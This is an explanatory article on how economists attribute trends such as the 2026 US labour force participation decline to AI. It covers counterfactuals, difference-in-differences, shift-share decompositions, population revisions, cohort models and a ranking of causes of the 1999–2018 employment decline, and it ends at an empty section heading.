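# Attributing broad social trends to AI amid many competing causes

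## What it means to say that AI caused a trend

Saying that artificial intelligence (AI) caused a social trend means that the trend would have been smaller, or would not have happened, without AI. Economists make such claims about jobs and wages, and other researchers make them about school results or teenagers' mental health. The claims are hard to check because AI spread through whole countries in a few years, and many other things changed at the same time.

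One example is the fall in the American labour force participation rate, the share of people aged 16 and over who are working or looking for work. The rate was 62.5% in November 2025, according to official figures reported in Industrial Supply Magazine's *Manufacturing, wholesale trade employment remain flat in November* (2025), and had fallen to 61.4% by July 2026. Axios' *Aging U.S. demographics jolt labor market data* (2026) reports that this was the lowest rate since 1976, excluding the pandemic. In a population of about 275 million, a fall of 1.1 percentage points means some three million fewer people in the labour force than at the old rate.

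AI got part of the blame for the fall in labor force participation. In April, Marketplace Tech's podcast episode *One way to avoid AI altogether?* (2026) described older workers who would rather retire than learn to work with AI. In July, Gioino (2026), in *Labor force participation falls to 61.5%*, acknowledged that people were blaming AI but reported a different explanation from Laura Ullrich, an economist at the job site Indeed, who said that baby boomers are retiring, immigration has dropped, and employers cannot find enough workers. In September, Fanzeres (2026), in *Fewer Americans Are Working or Looking for a Job*, listed the theories circulating among bank economists, which included ageing, retirements made affordable by a booming stock market, the immigration crackdown, faulty seasonal adjustment and weak hiring, but not AI. The economist Christopher Herrington, interviewed in August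 for VCU News' *Historically low labor force participation rate should be viewed with broader insight*, called the evidence on AI's part mixed.

Meanwhile the trend itself changed. The August issue of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) put labor force participation half a point below its January level. The release for October reported a rate of 61.9% and little net change since January. The latest figure, for November 2026, is 61.8%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). The fall since November 2025 was therefore 1.1 points as of August but is now 0.7 points. The St. Louis Fed's *What's Behind the Sharp Drop in Labor Force Participation?* (2026) attributes more than half of the fall up to June to a correction to the population data and to ageing.

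### The two rates

The participation figures come from a monthly survey of about 60,000 households, which sorts everyone aged 16 and over into three classes. People are employed if, in the survey week, they did any paid work, worked in their own business, or worked at least 15 unpaid hours in a family business. They are unemployed if they had no job, were available for work and had actively looked for it in the previous four weeks. Everyone else is outside the labour force, including most retired people, many students, and people who would like a job but have stopped looking. The participation rate is the employed and the unemployed together as a percentage of the population. The employment-to-population ratio counts only the employed.

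Someone who loses a job to a chatbot and keeps looking for work lowers the employment-to-population ratio at once, but participation falls only if she stops looking. She is then no longer counted as unemployed, so a falling unemployment rate can be bad news. In July 2026 the economy lost jobs while unemployment fell, which worried some economists consulted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) because it meant that people were leaving the labour force.

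Over the year to November 2026, participation fell by 0.7 points, but the employment-to-population ratio fell only from 59.6% to 59.3% (the second figure is from Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report*, 2026). More than half of the fall in participation was therefore a fall in the share of people looking for work. That could mean people became discouraged, possibly because of AI. But Fanzeres reported in September that few of the people added to the group outside the labour force since January say they want a job, which fits retirement better than discouragement.

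There is little reason to look for any cause behind small movements. The Bureau of Labor Statistics treats a monthly change in employment in this survey as statistically significant only above about 650,000 people. November's fall of 178,000 in the labour force is well within sampling error.

### What would have happened otherwise

Saying that AI caused a trend means comparing what happened with what would have happened without AI, which economists call the counterfactual. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so every estimate of AI's effect depends on an estimate of it, and most disputes about the effect are disputes about the counterfactual.

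The simplest way to estimate what would have happened without AI is to extend an old trend. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, described a report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, and RAISE US. Its researchers extended the 2005 to 2019 growth path of American white-collar employment, which gives about 33.4 million jobs now. There are about 31.9 million, so 1.5 million are "missing", and AI may be to blame.

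The subtraction measures the effect of everything that made the years since 2019 different from the years before, including higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom, as the researchers warn. AI's effect could also be larger than 1.5 million, since some other change may have raised white-collar employment and hidden part of the losses.

Interest rates are an example of a confounder, another cause that changes along with AI and affects the same outcome. If interest rates rose and AI arrived in 2022, and both discourage firms from hiring programmers, a simple before-and-after comparison attributes their combined effect to AI.

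A trend can also cause AI use to rise. Joe Brusuelas, chief economist of the consultancy RSM US, argued in HR Dive that the exit of older workers will push American businesses to substitute more AI for labour. Where that happens, AI use rises as labour force participation falls, although AI did not cause the fall.

Whether AI caused a trend also depends on what "without AI" is taken to remove. Fanzeres reported that Bank of America's economists linked the retirements to a rise of more than 35% in the S&P 500 share index over two years, and Fortune (2026) had made a similar suggestion in August. Enthusiasm for AI companies drove a good part of that rise. If a 63-year-old accountant retires because chip-maker shares have increased the value of her pension fund, AI did in a sense cause her to leave, though no machine took over any of her work. She would still have retired in a world without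 AI products but with the stock boom, but not in a world without either. Both counterfactuals are legitimate to use, but only the first is useful for a policy on displaced workers, and a claim that AI caused the retirements is ambiguous unless it specifies which one it uses.

### Any effect, how much, and what share

People arguing about whether AI caused a trend often treat three questions as one: whether AI had any effect, how large the effect was, and what share of the trend it explains.

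The easiest claim to support is that AI had some effect on a trend, but it is also the least informative, because one person who retired to avoid a chatbot is enough to make it true. Even if 100,000 people did so, the labor force participation rate would fall by less than 0.04 points. That is about 3% of the fall between November 2025 and July 2026, or about 5% of the fall between November 2025 and November 2026. The same effect is a larger share over the longer period because the total fall was smaller.

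Shares can mislead in other ways too. Causes can pull against each other. If ageing takes one percentage point off participation while better wages add half a point, the total fall is half a point and ageing "explains" 200% of it. Causes can also depend on each other. A firm might leave a junior post empty only because credit is expensive and AI can also cover most of the work. Removing either cause would save the job, so each accounts for the whole loss and the two shares add up to 200%. Better statistics cannot fix this, because the causes act jointly. Anyone reporting a share should say which cause they are removing and what they are holding fixed.

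A denial that AI caused a trend can also mean several things. "There is no evidence that AI caused the decline" may mean that someone measured the effect precisely and found it close to zero, or that the estimate was too rough to distinguish a large effect from none. Sometimes the speaker accepts that AI had an effect and means only that it was a small part of the whole. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a July 2026 brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), judged that AI's effect on overall employment was probably small and that AI might be part of the reason recent graduates were struggling. Both can be true because new graduates are a small part of the workforce.

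### Difference-in-differences in four numbers

The most common way to build a better counterfactual than an extended trend is to base it on people whom AI has affected less. This method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change over time in a more affected group with the change in a less affected group. It needs four numbers. Here are invented ones for 100 people trained in office work, much of which AI can do, and 100 trained in the building trades, where AI can do little of the work.

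| | Have a job before AI | Have a job after AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-trained | 80 | 74 | −6 |
| Trades-trained | 70 | 68 | −2 |

A before-and-after comparison would attribute all six lost office jobs to AI. But the trades also lost two jobs, and AI is very unlikely to have replaced bricklayers. If those two losses reflect something general, such as a slowing economy, the office group would probably have lost two jobs without AI. Its counterfactual is then 78 jobs rather than 80, and the estimated effect of AI is 74 − 78, or four jobs lost. Subtracting the change in the trades from the change in the office group gives the same figure: −6 − (−2) = −4.

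The method assumes only that the office group and the trades would have changed by the same amount without AI. The groups can start at different levels, as they do here, at 80 and 70. Nobody can observe whether the assumption holds, but researchers can look at earlier years. If office employment was already falling relative to the trades before AI arrived (a pre-trend), the assumption is doubtful.

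Even when the assumption holds, the four jobs are a relative effect, meaning the gap that opened between the groups. The aggregate effect is the change AI made to the total across both groups, and it cannot be calculated from the four numbers alone. The total in the example fell from 150 jobs to 142. The following three cases assume that both groups would have changed equally without AI, but differ in what that common change was.

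| Jobs each group would have lost without AI | AI's effect on office group | AI's effect on trades group | AI's effect on total | AI's share of the 8 lost jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −4 | 0 | −4 | half |
| 4 | −2 | +2 | 0 | none |
| 0 | −6 | −2 | −8 | all |

The top row shows the ordinary reading, in which AI has no effect on the trades. In the middle row, AI eliminates two jobs in the office group and creates two in the trades, for example by setting off a boom in data-centre building. In the bottom row, AI reduces jobs in both groups, perhaps because laid-off office workers spend less on home repairs or compete for trades jobs. The gap between the groups is four jobs in every row. An effect of AI on the comparison group is called a spillover, and depending on its sign, the same gap is compatible with AI having caused none of the decline or all of it.

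SIEPR's brief makes this kind of comparison. Between 2022 and 2026 the unemployment rate rose by 0.77 percentage points among workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, meaning those where AI could do the largest part of the work, and by 0.85 points among workers in the least exposed fifth. The difference-in-differences is −0.08, so the exposed workers did very slightly better, and SIEPR took this as a sign of a generally softening labour market. The result is decent evidence against mass layoffs but weaker evidence against an effect on hiring, because the unemployment rate leaves out anyone who has stopped looking for work, and a graduate who has never had a job has no occupation to be counted in. The Burning Glass researchers likewise say that their missing workers were never hired, rather than laid off.

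### What else changed around ChatGPT's release

Most arguments about AI and jobs start from 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Many other events around that time could also have affected jobs.

- From March 2020, the pandemic moved much office work into the home, and a good part of it stayed there. Remote work slows learning on the job, which according to SIEPR makes young recruits less valuable to an employer.
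- From 2020 to 2022, firms hired far beyond their later needs, technology firms above all, and then stopped. Meta announced 11,000 job cuts on 9 November 2022, three weeks before ChatGPT came out.
- From January 2022, a change to section 174 of the US tax code stopped firms from deducting the cost of software development in the year they paid it. They had to spread it over five years, or fifteen for work done abroad. A firm with $1 million in revenue and $1 million in programmers' salaries had previously had no taxable profit. Now it could deduct only $100,000 in the first year and owed tax on the other $900,000. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic work in July 2025.
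- From March 2022, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised interest rates from near zero, passing 5% in 2023.
- From 2022, immigration first surged and then fell away, steeply so after the Trump administration's restrictions of 2025. By late 2026 the economist Dean Baker was describing net immigration to Xinhua as near zero. Foreign-born residents are more likely than the native-born to be in the labour force, by about 66% to 61% in Fanzeres's figures, so fewer arrivals lower the average.

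The tax change, the first rate rise and ChatGPT all fall within eleven months. That might not matter if the competing causes had affected different people, but junior software developers were exposed to nearly all of them. Their jobs are highly exposed to AI and easy to do from home. The tax rule raised the cost of employing them, and their likely employers had over-hired or relied on cheap capital. Each of these causes would lead us to expect a slump in junior developer hiring beginning around the end of 2022.

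Dating the causes more precisely is of limited help, because their effects are delayed. A firm may take a year to cut its hiring plans after a rate rise. Many firms felt the tax change only when they filed their returns in 2023. Employers did not reorganise any work around ChatGPT until well after its release. Because every cause on the list has an unknown delay of several months, the order in which the causes appeared is weak evidence of the order of their effects.

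Timing can sometimes show that a cause did not start a trend. SIEPR cites two papers in which hiring in AI-exposed occupations began to fall after the Federal Reserve started raising interest rates but before ChatGPT existed, so ChatGPT did not start the decline. AI may still have deepened it afterwards, and SIEPR finds a direct effect more plausible from 2024, when both the models and their use had advanced.

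The labor force participation rate stayed between 62.4% and 62.7% from early 2023 to late 2025, according to the St. Louis Fed, while use of AI at work was growing fast. Anyone who attributes the 2026 change to AI has to explain why AI had no visible effect for almost three years and then a large one within eight months. One possible explanation is that AI systems became able to carry out whole tasks unaided at about that time. But the immigration restrictions and the stock boom fit the dates at least as well, so timing can't show which explanation is right.

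### The order of work

It makes sense to start by removing the part of the trend that ageing and data revisions produced, since AI isn't needed to explain a change in population weights. Economists have had years to study an older case, the fall in American employment between 1999 and 2018, and their work shows how to add up several causes without counting anything twice.

The analyst turns to AI only after that, choosing a measure of exposure, comparing workers in more and less exposed jobs, and testing the rival causes listed above. If that comparison is too weak, other designs may work better. Shift-share instruments rely on a national shock affecting some towns more than others because their industries differ. Adopter comparisons contrast firms and workers that use AI with those that do not. A synthetic control is a weighted average of unaffected places or groups, with weights chosen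 so that the average matches the past of the affected place or group.

Most of these designs estimate relative effects, so a claim about the whole economy requires a further argument about spillovers. Studies of mental health and learning require the same steps but have poorer data. Anyone who publishes monthly estimates of AI's effects has to repeat these steps under time pressure, using figures that may be revised within months.

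## Removing ageing and data revisions from the participation decline

About 19% of Americans aged 65 and over are in the labour force, compared with about 84% of those aged 25 to 54. As the population ages, the overall participation rate falls even if the rate at each age stays the same. Subtracting this effect from a decline shows how much is left to explain.

The usual tool is a shift-share decomposition, which splits the change in an average between changes in the sizes of groups and changes inside the groups. (The shift-share instrument, a tool for estimating causes, has only the name in common with it.) Hotchkiss, in *Digging Deeper Into Declining Labor Force Participation*, wrote it this way for the Atlanta Fed:

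change in overall rate = Σ (new share − old share) × old rate + Σ (new rate − old rate) × new share

A group's share is its fraction of the population, its rate is its participation rate, and Σ is the sum over all groups. The first sum is the effect of changes in the groups' shares. The second is the effect of changes in participation within groups, which economists often call "behaviour".

Here is an invented population with two groups.

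| | Share before | Rate before | Share after | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 80% | 75% | 70% | 70% |
| 65 and over | 20% | 20% | 30% | 20% |

The overall rate falls nine points, from 64% (0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 20) to 55%. The change in age shares lowers it by 5.5 points (−10 × 0.75 + 10 × 0.20), and the change in participation within age groups lowers it by 3.5 points (−5 × 0.70). Ageing therefore accounts for 61% of the fall.

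Multiplying the share changes by the new rates and the rate changes by the old shares is equally valid. That gives −5 points for ageing and −4 for changes in rates, so ageing accounts for 56% of the decline. The half-point difference arises because a fall in the younger share of the population lowers overall participation less once younger people participate less. Many economists average the old and new weights, as the St. Louis Fed does. The choice hardly matters over a few months but can matter a good deal over decades, when shares and rates both change a lot.

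The contributions of single groups can also mislead. In the example, the older group's share term is +2 points, as if a growing retired population raised participation, and the formula assigns the whole loss to the shrinking younger group. Subtracting the overall rate of 64% from each group's rate before multiplying gives −4.4 points for the older group and −1.1 for the younger. The sum is still −5.5, but the growth of the older group now counts as lowering participation.

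### The January revision

Some of the share changes in 2026 came from new population estimates rather than ageing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics weights its survey answers to match Census Bureau population estimates by age, sex, race and Hispanic ethnicity. Each January it adopts new estimates without revising earlier months, which produces jumps in the data. The Roosevelt Institute's *The Other Big Jobs Revision That Matters This Year* lists population changes of 1.12 million, −450,000 and 3.05 million people in three successive Januaries.

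The 2026 revision barely altered the estimated size of the population but changed its make-up. The Census Bureau brought in age and sex detail from the 2020 census and lowered its estimate of immigration, which reduced the estimated number of men aged 25 to 54 and increased that of women aged 65 and over. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Adjustments to Household Survey Population Estimates in January 2026* (2026) compares the December 2025 survey results under the old and new population weights. The same responses gave a participation rate of 62.1% with the old weights and 61.7% with the new ones. The new weights also lowered the estimated labour force by 1.4 million people but left the unemployment rate at 4.1%.

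Any comparison of a month in 2025 with a month in 2026 includes this break. When the November figures came out, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reported that the labour force had shrunk by a million in a year. *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (Berger, 2026) objected that it had grown by 337,000 on consistent weights.

Berger's figure is based on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Experimental series accounting for January 2026 population control effects*, which carries the revision back to April 2020. The series multiplies each month's official labour force by two factors, one correcting the size of the population that month and the other its composition. The composition factor comes from the December comparison and is about 0.9925 for the labour force. Multiplying the published participation rate of 62.5% for November 2025 by that factor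 gives roughly 62.0%. The rate was 61.8% in November 2026, so the correction reduces the year's fall from 0.7 points to about 0.2.

The composition factor is the same for every month back to 2020, which is crude because the error presumably built up over time. This hardly matters for November 2025, which is one month from the December comparison. Berger warns that the next Census estimates, due within weeks, could change the results again.

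### What is left after the subtraction

The two main decompositions of the decline cover slightly different periods.

| | Period | Total fall | From population shares | From rates within groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| St. Louis Fed | Dec 2025 to June 2026 | 0.82 points | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Employ America | July 2025 to July 2026 | 0.80 points | 0.55 | 0.25 |

The St. Louis Fed used four age groups and also separated the revision from ordinary ageing. It extended each group's 2025 trend into January and counted anything beyond the trend as revision. The share of people aged 65 and over normally rises by about 0.04 percentage points a month, but it rose by 0.62 in January. By this estimate, the revision explains 43% of the fall, ageing 16%, and lower participation within age groups the remaining 41%.

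Employ America, a think tank, used finer age groups and did not separate the revision from ageing. It found a decline of 0.25 points within groups, of which people aged 65 and over accounted for 0.11 points and younger people for about 0.14.

The width of the age groups matters much more here than the choice of weights. With the St. Louis Fed's figures, swapping old weights for new moves the within-group part by less than 0.01 points. Merging the two oldest groups, 55 to 64 and 65 and over, raises it from 0.33 to about 0.56 points, or from 41% of the fall to more than two thirds. This happens because people who turn 65 stay in the merged group, so their retirement looks like a change in behaviour at a given age. The economist Jed Kolko, whom Axios consulted, found that participation among over-55s fell in 2026 because baby boomers were moving into the older end of the group rather than because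 more people retired early.

Even four age groups are probably too few. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' December comparison puts the revision's effect at 0.46 points before rounding, while the St. Louis Fed's age groups capture only 0.35. The remaining tenth of a point probably reflects the shift from men to women in the revised population and other changes that an age breakdown cannot capture. In a table with only age groups, that tenth appears as a change in behaviour.

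The published participation rate fell 0.7 percentage points in the year to November 2026. The revision accounts for nearly 0.5 points of that, and ageing for between 0.2 (Morgan Stanley's estimate, which Fanzeres reported) and 0.25 (the St. Louis Fed's). That leaves about zero, give or take roughly 0.1 for rounding. This is consistent with an older official projection, cited by the economics blog Calculated Risk (2025), that demographic change would lower participation to 61.1% by 2034. A straight line from 62.5% in November 2025 to that figure, once shifted down by the size of the revision, passes through about 61.9% in November 2026, close to the actual rate of 61.8%.

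### The June drop and the case for weak demand

A remainder of zero over the year can still include large monthly changes. The St. Louis Fed attributes only 0.09 points of a 0.56-point decline up to May to within-group changes. In June, participation among people aged 25 to 54 fell by 0.6 points, the first monthly change of that size since January 1968, outside the early pandemic. This group is 47% of the population, so its drop accounts for nearly all of the overall 0.3-point fall that month.

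Before the drop, prime-age participation was at its highest in nearly 25 years, according to Employ America's *Labor Market Recap January 2026* (2026). In June it fell back to 83.3%, about where it had been for most of 2023 to 2025, and it regained only 0.1 points in July. But by November, in Berger's figures, 80.7% of prime-age people had a job, close to January's peak of 80.9%, so the drop had little lasting effect on employment.

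Some economists still think weak demand for workers explains part of the decline. Hotchkiss, who decomposed the decline up to August 2025, found that participation had fallen within most groups and suggested discouragement as a possible reason. She pointed to a fall in temporary employment and to more people telling surveys that jobs are hard to get. Gould argued in *A weakening labor market*, written for the Economic Policy Institute in December 2026, that unemployment had fallen for the "wrong" reasons, because workers had left the labour force. Wage data also support this view. Rainey noted that hourly pay rose by 3% over the year while prices rose by 3.7%. If workers were scarce only because so many chose to retire, employers would be expected to bid pay up.

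There is little direct evidence of discouragement, though. One of Hotchkiss's five groups was all native-born people aged 55 and over, so her figure for changed behaviour includes the retirements that Kolko attributes to ageing. In October the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 448,000 discouraged workers, people who want a job and have looked within the past year but have stopped because they believe there is none for them. That is 0.16% of the population, so even if all of them had given up since the previous autumn, they would have lowered participation by less than 0.2 points. The wider group of people outside the labour force who say they want a job fell from 6.2 million in May to 5.9 million in July, while participation was falling fastest. However, these counts miss people who have given up on work entirely and tell the interviewer they are retired.

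The autumn data also count against weak demand as an explanation. Veronica Clark, an economist at Citigroup, told Fanzeres that summer falls in participation had tended to reverse later in the year, and participation rose from 61.4% in July to 61.9% in October. Unemployment did not rise with it, though Michael Gapen of Morgan Stanley had expected that a rebound might push it up. The unemployment rate was 4.1% in July and 4.0% in November, which suggests that most of those who came back found work.

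### Age groups and cohorts

Marketplace's *Why are so many men opting out of the labor force?* (2026) describes a growing number of men in their prime working years who doubt that looking for a job is worth it. Men of that age once had a participation rate of 95%, so the decline is long-standing. A decomposition by age group cannot distinguish a new change in behaviour from an old one working its way through the population.

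Suppose that men born between 1975 and 1984 have a participation rate three points lower, at every age, than men born in the previous decade. The 45-to-54 age group consists entirely of the older cohort in 2019 and entirely of the younger one in 2029. The group's rate therefore falls by three points while AI is spreading, even though no man has changed his behaviour. A fixed-group decomposition counts all three points as a within-group change.

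Cohort models, which follow people by year of birth, are meant to deal with this. Hornstein and Kudlyak (2026), in *Trends in Labor Force Participation and Unemployment, 1976–2024*, divided the population into 44 groups by age, sex and education, and described each group's participation rate in each year as a sum:

rate = cohort effect + age effect + business-cycle effect + noise

The cohort effect applies to people born in a given year and stays with them for life. The age effect applies to an age bracket and can drift slowly over time, except in the youngest bracket, where the economists hold it fixed. To separate the two, they set the effect of the first entering cohort to zero. The business-cycle effect follows unemployment, with lags of up to three years. They also smoothed out the large past revisions to the population figures. Recalculating the weights every year largely removes the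 problem of choosing between old and new ones.

Leaving the business cycle aside, they found that participation fell by 4.4 points between the mid-1990s and 2024. Ageing lowered it by 4.3 points and declines within groups lowered it by another 2.3. Together these exceed the total fall by 2.2 points, most of which was offset by rising education. The San Francisco Fed's *How Labor Force Participation Has Diverged Across Genders* (2026) reports that changes within groups lowered men's participation by about nine points between 1976 and 2024 and raised women's by about six. Almost all of both changes came from new cohorts replacing old ones. Among the least educated men, the gap opened around 1980 in the 25-to-34 bracket and then appeared in each older bracket in turn.

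This gives a better baseline than last year's rate for assessing a claim about AI. If the men now entering an age bracket were already less likely to work at 25, their arrival explains a fall that might otherwise be blamed on AI. But the data end in 2024, so the model cannot show what happened in 2026. Its forecast of a further 1.5-point decline over twenty years also starts from population figures that predate the January revision.

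### What the decomposition cannot show

The within-group part of a decline is what remains after removing ageing and data revisions, so it doesn't identify a cause. It would combine retirements funded by stock market gains, immigrants staying away from work for fear of arrest, and workers who gave up because of AI. Hornstein and Kudlyak make the same point about their cohort effects, which could reflect trade, automation, schooling, health, policy or family structure. A remainder near zero doesn't limit how large AI's effect could be either, since some other change within the groups may have offset it.

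A cohort model can also hide an effect of AI. If AI makes it harder for people leaving college in 2026 to start their careers, and the setback lasts, the model will estimate lower participation for their cohort, just as it would if the cause were poor health.

AI could even affect participation by changing the shares, which the method treats as needing no behavioural explanation. In Hornstein and Kudlyak's averages for 2016 to 2024, 86.2% of prime-age people with some education beyond high school were in the labour force, against 74.6% of those without. Suppose that because of AI, young people amounting to 1% of the population decided that college was no longer worth the money. Once they reached prime age, participation would be about 0.12 points lower if the gap stayed the same, and a decomposition by education would attribute the whole decline to composition. The same goes for retirement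 if the analyst makes retired people a separate group, because retiring to avoid AI then counts as a change in shares rather than rates.

Grouping people by age and sex alone is safer, since AI changes neither. But the long rise in education, which pushes participation up, then counts as a within-group change and can mask a fall in participation within those groups. An analyst who suspects that AI is changing how long people study can run the decomposition with and without education and compare the within-group changes.

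## Adding up the causes of a long decline in employment

Arithmetic alone can remove the effects of ageing and data revisions from a decline in employment, but dividing the rest among causes requires evidence about what each cause does. Economists have done this most fully for an older case, the fall in the American employment-to-population ratio from 64.3% in 1999 to 60.4% in 2018, or 3.8 percentage points before rounding. Both years came late in an economic expansion, so the comparison leaves out most of the effect of recessions. Abraham and Kearney (2020), in *Explaining the Decline in the US Employment-to-Population Ratio*, reviewed the research on sixteen suspected causes and estimated the contribution of as many as they could.

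They asked whether each possible cause affects employment, and whether it changed after 1999 in a way that would have lowered employment. Some popular explanations fail the second test. The US has no national entitlement to paid parental leave, which may keep some mothers out of work, but it had none in 1999 either, so the lack of one can't explain a fall since then. AI easily passes the second test because its use has grown so fast. The dispute about AI is over whether it affects employment.

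### One calculation in full

For each cause that passed both tests, Abraham and Kearney took an estimate of its effect per unit, multiplied it by the number of units added, and worked out how much higher the 2018 ratio would have been without the lost jobs. Industrial robots are the clearest case. The US had 79,959 of them in 1999 and about 279,683 in 2018, an increase of 199,724. Acemoglu and Restrepo had estimated in *Robots and Jobs* (2017) that each additional robot eliminates about 5.6 jobs on balance. The rest is two lines of arithmetic:

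199,724 robots × 5.6 jobs = 1.12 million jobs

1.12 million jobs ÷ 258 million people aged 16 and over = 0.43 percentage points

Most of the uncertainty is in the estimate of 5.6 jobs lost per robot. Acemoglu and Restrepo used a shift-share instrument to compare local areas between 1990 and 2007, and first estimated 6.2. Allowing for trade between areas reduced that to 5.6. More cautious assumptions would roughly halve it, reducing robots' contribution from 0.43 points to about 0.23.

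The calculation also assumes that each robot installed after 2007 displaced as many workers as an earlier one. Abraham and Kearney did not make the same assumption about imports from China. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2016) estimated that these imports eliminated 2.37 million American jobs between 1999 and 2011. Extending that estimate to 2018 in line with the growth of imports gives more than 3.1 million. But Bloom and colleagues (2019) found no net job losses from Chinese imports after 2007, so Abraham and Kearney kept the figure of 2.37 million. They cite no similar study of robots installed after 2007.

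### The ranking

| Cause | Estimated reduction in the employment-to-population ratio, 1999 to 2018 |
|---|---|
| Import competition from China | 0.92 points |
| Industrial robots | 0.43 |
| More people receiving disability benefits | 0.17 |
| More people with prison records | 0.12 |
| Higher minimum wages | 0.10 |
| Sum | 1.74 |

Abraham and Kearney judged that five other possible causes had almost no effect: food assistance, public health insurance, tax credits for low earners, the lack of family leave, and immigration. They declined to quantify the effects of the remaining six, which were child care difficulties, better leisure technology, changing social norms, opioid use, occupational licensing, and frictions or mismatch in the labour market.

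The evidence behind the figures in the table varies a lot, though they look equally precise. The disability figure draws on a natural experiment in which some applicants for benefits happened to get a strict examiner and others a lenient one. Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2013) found that, among applicants whose result depended on the examiner, employment two years later would have been 28 percentage points higher without the benefits. The prison figure relies partly on an assumption that 60% of America's 6.5 million former prisoners served time because sentencing became tougher. Abraham and Kearney are more confident about which causes were large and which were small than about any particular number.

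Computers, probably the closest precedent for AI, are not in the table. Abraham and Kearney do discuss Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2015), which compared areas with more and less of the routine work that computers could take over. Overall employment did not fall in the more exposed areas, because other occupations grew as routine ones shrank, although women's employment did fall there. Robots and computers spread during the same decades but had quite different estimated effects on total employment, so it would be a mistake to assume that AI will resemble robots rather than computers.

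### Choosing the total

The five causes add up to 1.74 points, or 46% of the 3.8-point decline. But that decline is a net figure, which Abraham and Kearney break down by age and sex as follows.

| | Effect on the employment-to-population ratio |
|---|---|
| Changes in population shares, mostly ageing | −3.8 points |
| Lower employment rates among people aged 16 to 54 | −2.7 |
| Higher employment rates among people aged 55 and over | +1.6 |
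| Interaction of the two kinds of change | +1.0 |
| Total (differs from the sum because of rounding) | −3.8 |

The interaction term arises because older people became both more numerous and more likely to work.

Ageing alone was large enough to produce the whole net decline, so someone could truthfully attribute all of it to ageing and none to imports or robots. The five causes account for 64% of the 2.7 points lost among people under 55, and 27% of everything that pushed the ratio down. None of these denominators is quite right, because older people also lost jobs to imports and robots, and employment over 55 might otherwise have risen by more than it did. Abraham and Kearney avoid the problem by giving points rather than percentages in their ranking.

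The effects being added also have to refer to the same population. *Why has the employment–population ratio declined in the United States?* (Leith 2021), a summary for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, presents the 0.92 and 0.43 points as effects on prime-age people (25 to 54), but they are effects on everyone aged 16 and over. Prime-age people are 49% of that population, so if they had held all the lost jobs, the effect on their own ratio would have been about twice as large.

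Students account for some of the decline that the five causes leave unexplained. When Abraham and Kearney grouped people by education as well as age, lower employment rates under 55 reduced the ratio by 3.2 points, and students aged 16 to 24 accounted for 1.0 of that. Few of those students would otherwise have had factory jobs. Nunn, Parsons and Shambaugh (2019), in *Labor Force Nonparticipation*, argue that young people have moved from work into schooling, which should raise their employment later.

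### The case for labour supply

Imports and robots reduce the number of workers employers want, while other possible causes reduce the number of people who want to work or are able to. Falling wages suggest weaker demand for workers. Moffitt (2012), whom Abraham and Kearney cite, found that falling wages could explain much of the decline in employment between 1999 and 2007 among men and most groups of women, but not among unmarried mothers, whose wages rose. Nunn and colleagues report that researchers have generally considered weaker demand the main cause.

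But the ranking covers only the causes that Abraham and Kearney could measure, and the main suspected supply-side causes are among the six without a number. A cause labeled "unclear" could still have had a large effect, and two groups of economists have argued that one of these supply-side causes did.

Aguiar, Bils and colleagues (2021), in *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men*, used time diaries to show that men aged 21 to 30 spent 60% more time, or 2.7 more hours a week, on video games and other recreational computing in 2014–17 than in 2004–07. That could be a result of working less, which leaves more time to fill. The economists therefore estimated how gaming responds to extra leisure by comparing states and industries where working hours had fallen by different amounts. They found that 1% more leisure led to about 2.5% more gaming among young men, so young men's extra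 leisure should have raised gaming by 22%. They attributed the other 38 percentage points to better games, calculated how much more attractive these made leisure, and concluded that the improvements had reduced young men's working hours by 2.2%, nearly half of the total fall.

The 38 points are the weak part of the estimate because they are whatever the extra leisure did not predict. The model counts any general shift in taste towards gaming as an improvement in technology, so a change in fashion would look the same as a better console. Abraham and Kearney ask why games that everyone can buy would keep only young men from working. Aguiar and colleagues answer that young men's gaming increases most with free time. Abraham and Kearney suggest that young people may have become less embarrassed about living at home without a job. Among non-employed men in their twenties, 67% lived with a parent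 or close relative in 2012–15, up from 46% in 2000–03. Young women also became more likely to live with relatives, although gaming attracted them less.

The size of the effect also depends on the modelling. In the working paper, Aguiar, Bils and colleagues (2017) put the fall in hours at between 1.5% and 3.0%, or 38% to 79% of the gap between the fall in young men's hours and the smaller fall in older men's. Even the published estimate of 2.2% would not change the ranking much. Men aged 21 to 30 are about 9% of the population aged 16 and over, and roughly 80% of them have jobs. If the whole 2.2% came from men not working at all, the national employment ratio would fall by about 0.15 points, close to the figure for disability benefits.

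In *Where have all the workers gone?*, Krueger (2017) found in a survey that nearly half of prime-age men outside the labour force took pain medication every day. Brookings' *How the opioid epidemic has affected the U.S. labor force, county-by-county* (2017) reports that 40% of them said pain prevented them from accepting a job. Krueger also found that participation fell more between 1999–2001 and 2014–16 in counties with higher opioid prescription rates in 2015. He calculated that the rise in prescriptions could account for 43% of the decline among men and 25% among women.

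The figure for men was originally 20%. Brookings corrected a calculation error in January 2019, but Abraham and Kearney's review, published in September 2020, still has the old number. The correction would put opioids near the top of the ranking, if the relationship is causal. Abraham and Kearney left opioids out because of doubts about causation, not because the estimated effect was small. A county where factories have closed may have both fewer people in work and more people taking painkillers, and Charles and colleagues (2019) found that opioid prescriptions rose more in states that lost more manufacturing. Studies that used differences in doctors' prescribing habits to isolate the effect of the drugs have reached different results. Harris and colleagues (2017) found that more prescribing lowered employment, while Currie, Jin and Schnell (2018) found no effect on men and a small positive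 one on women.

### Five factors for young workers

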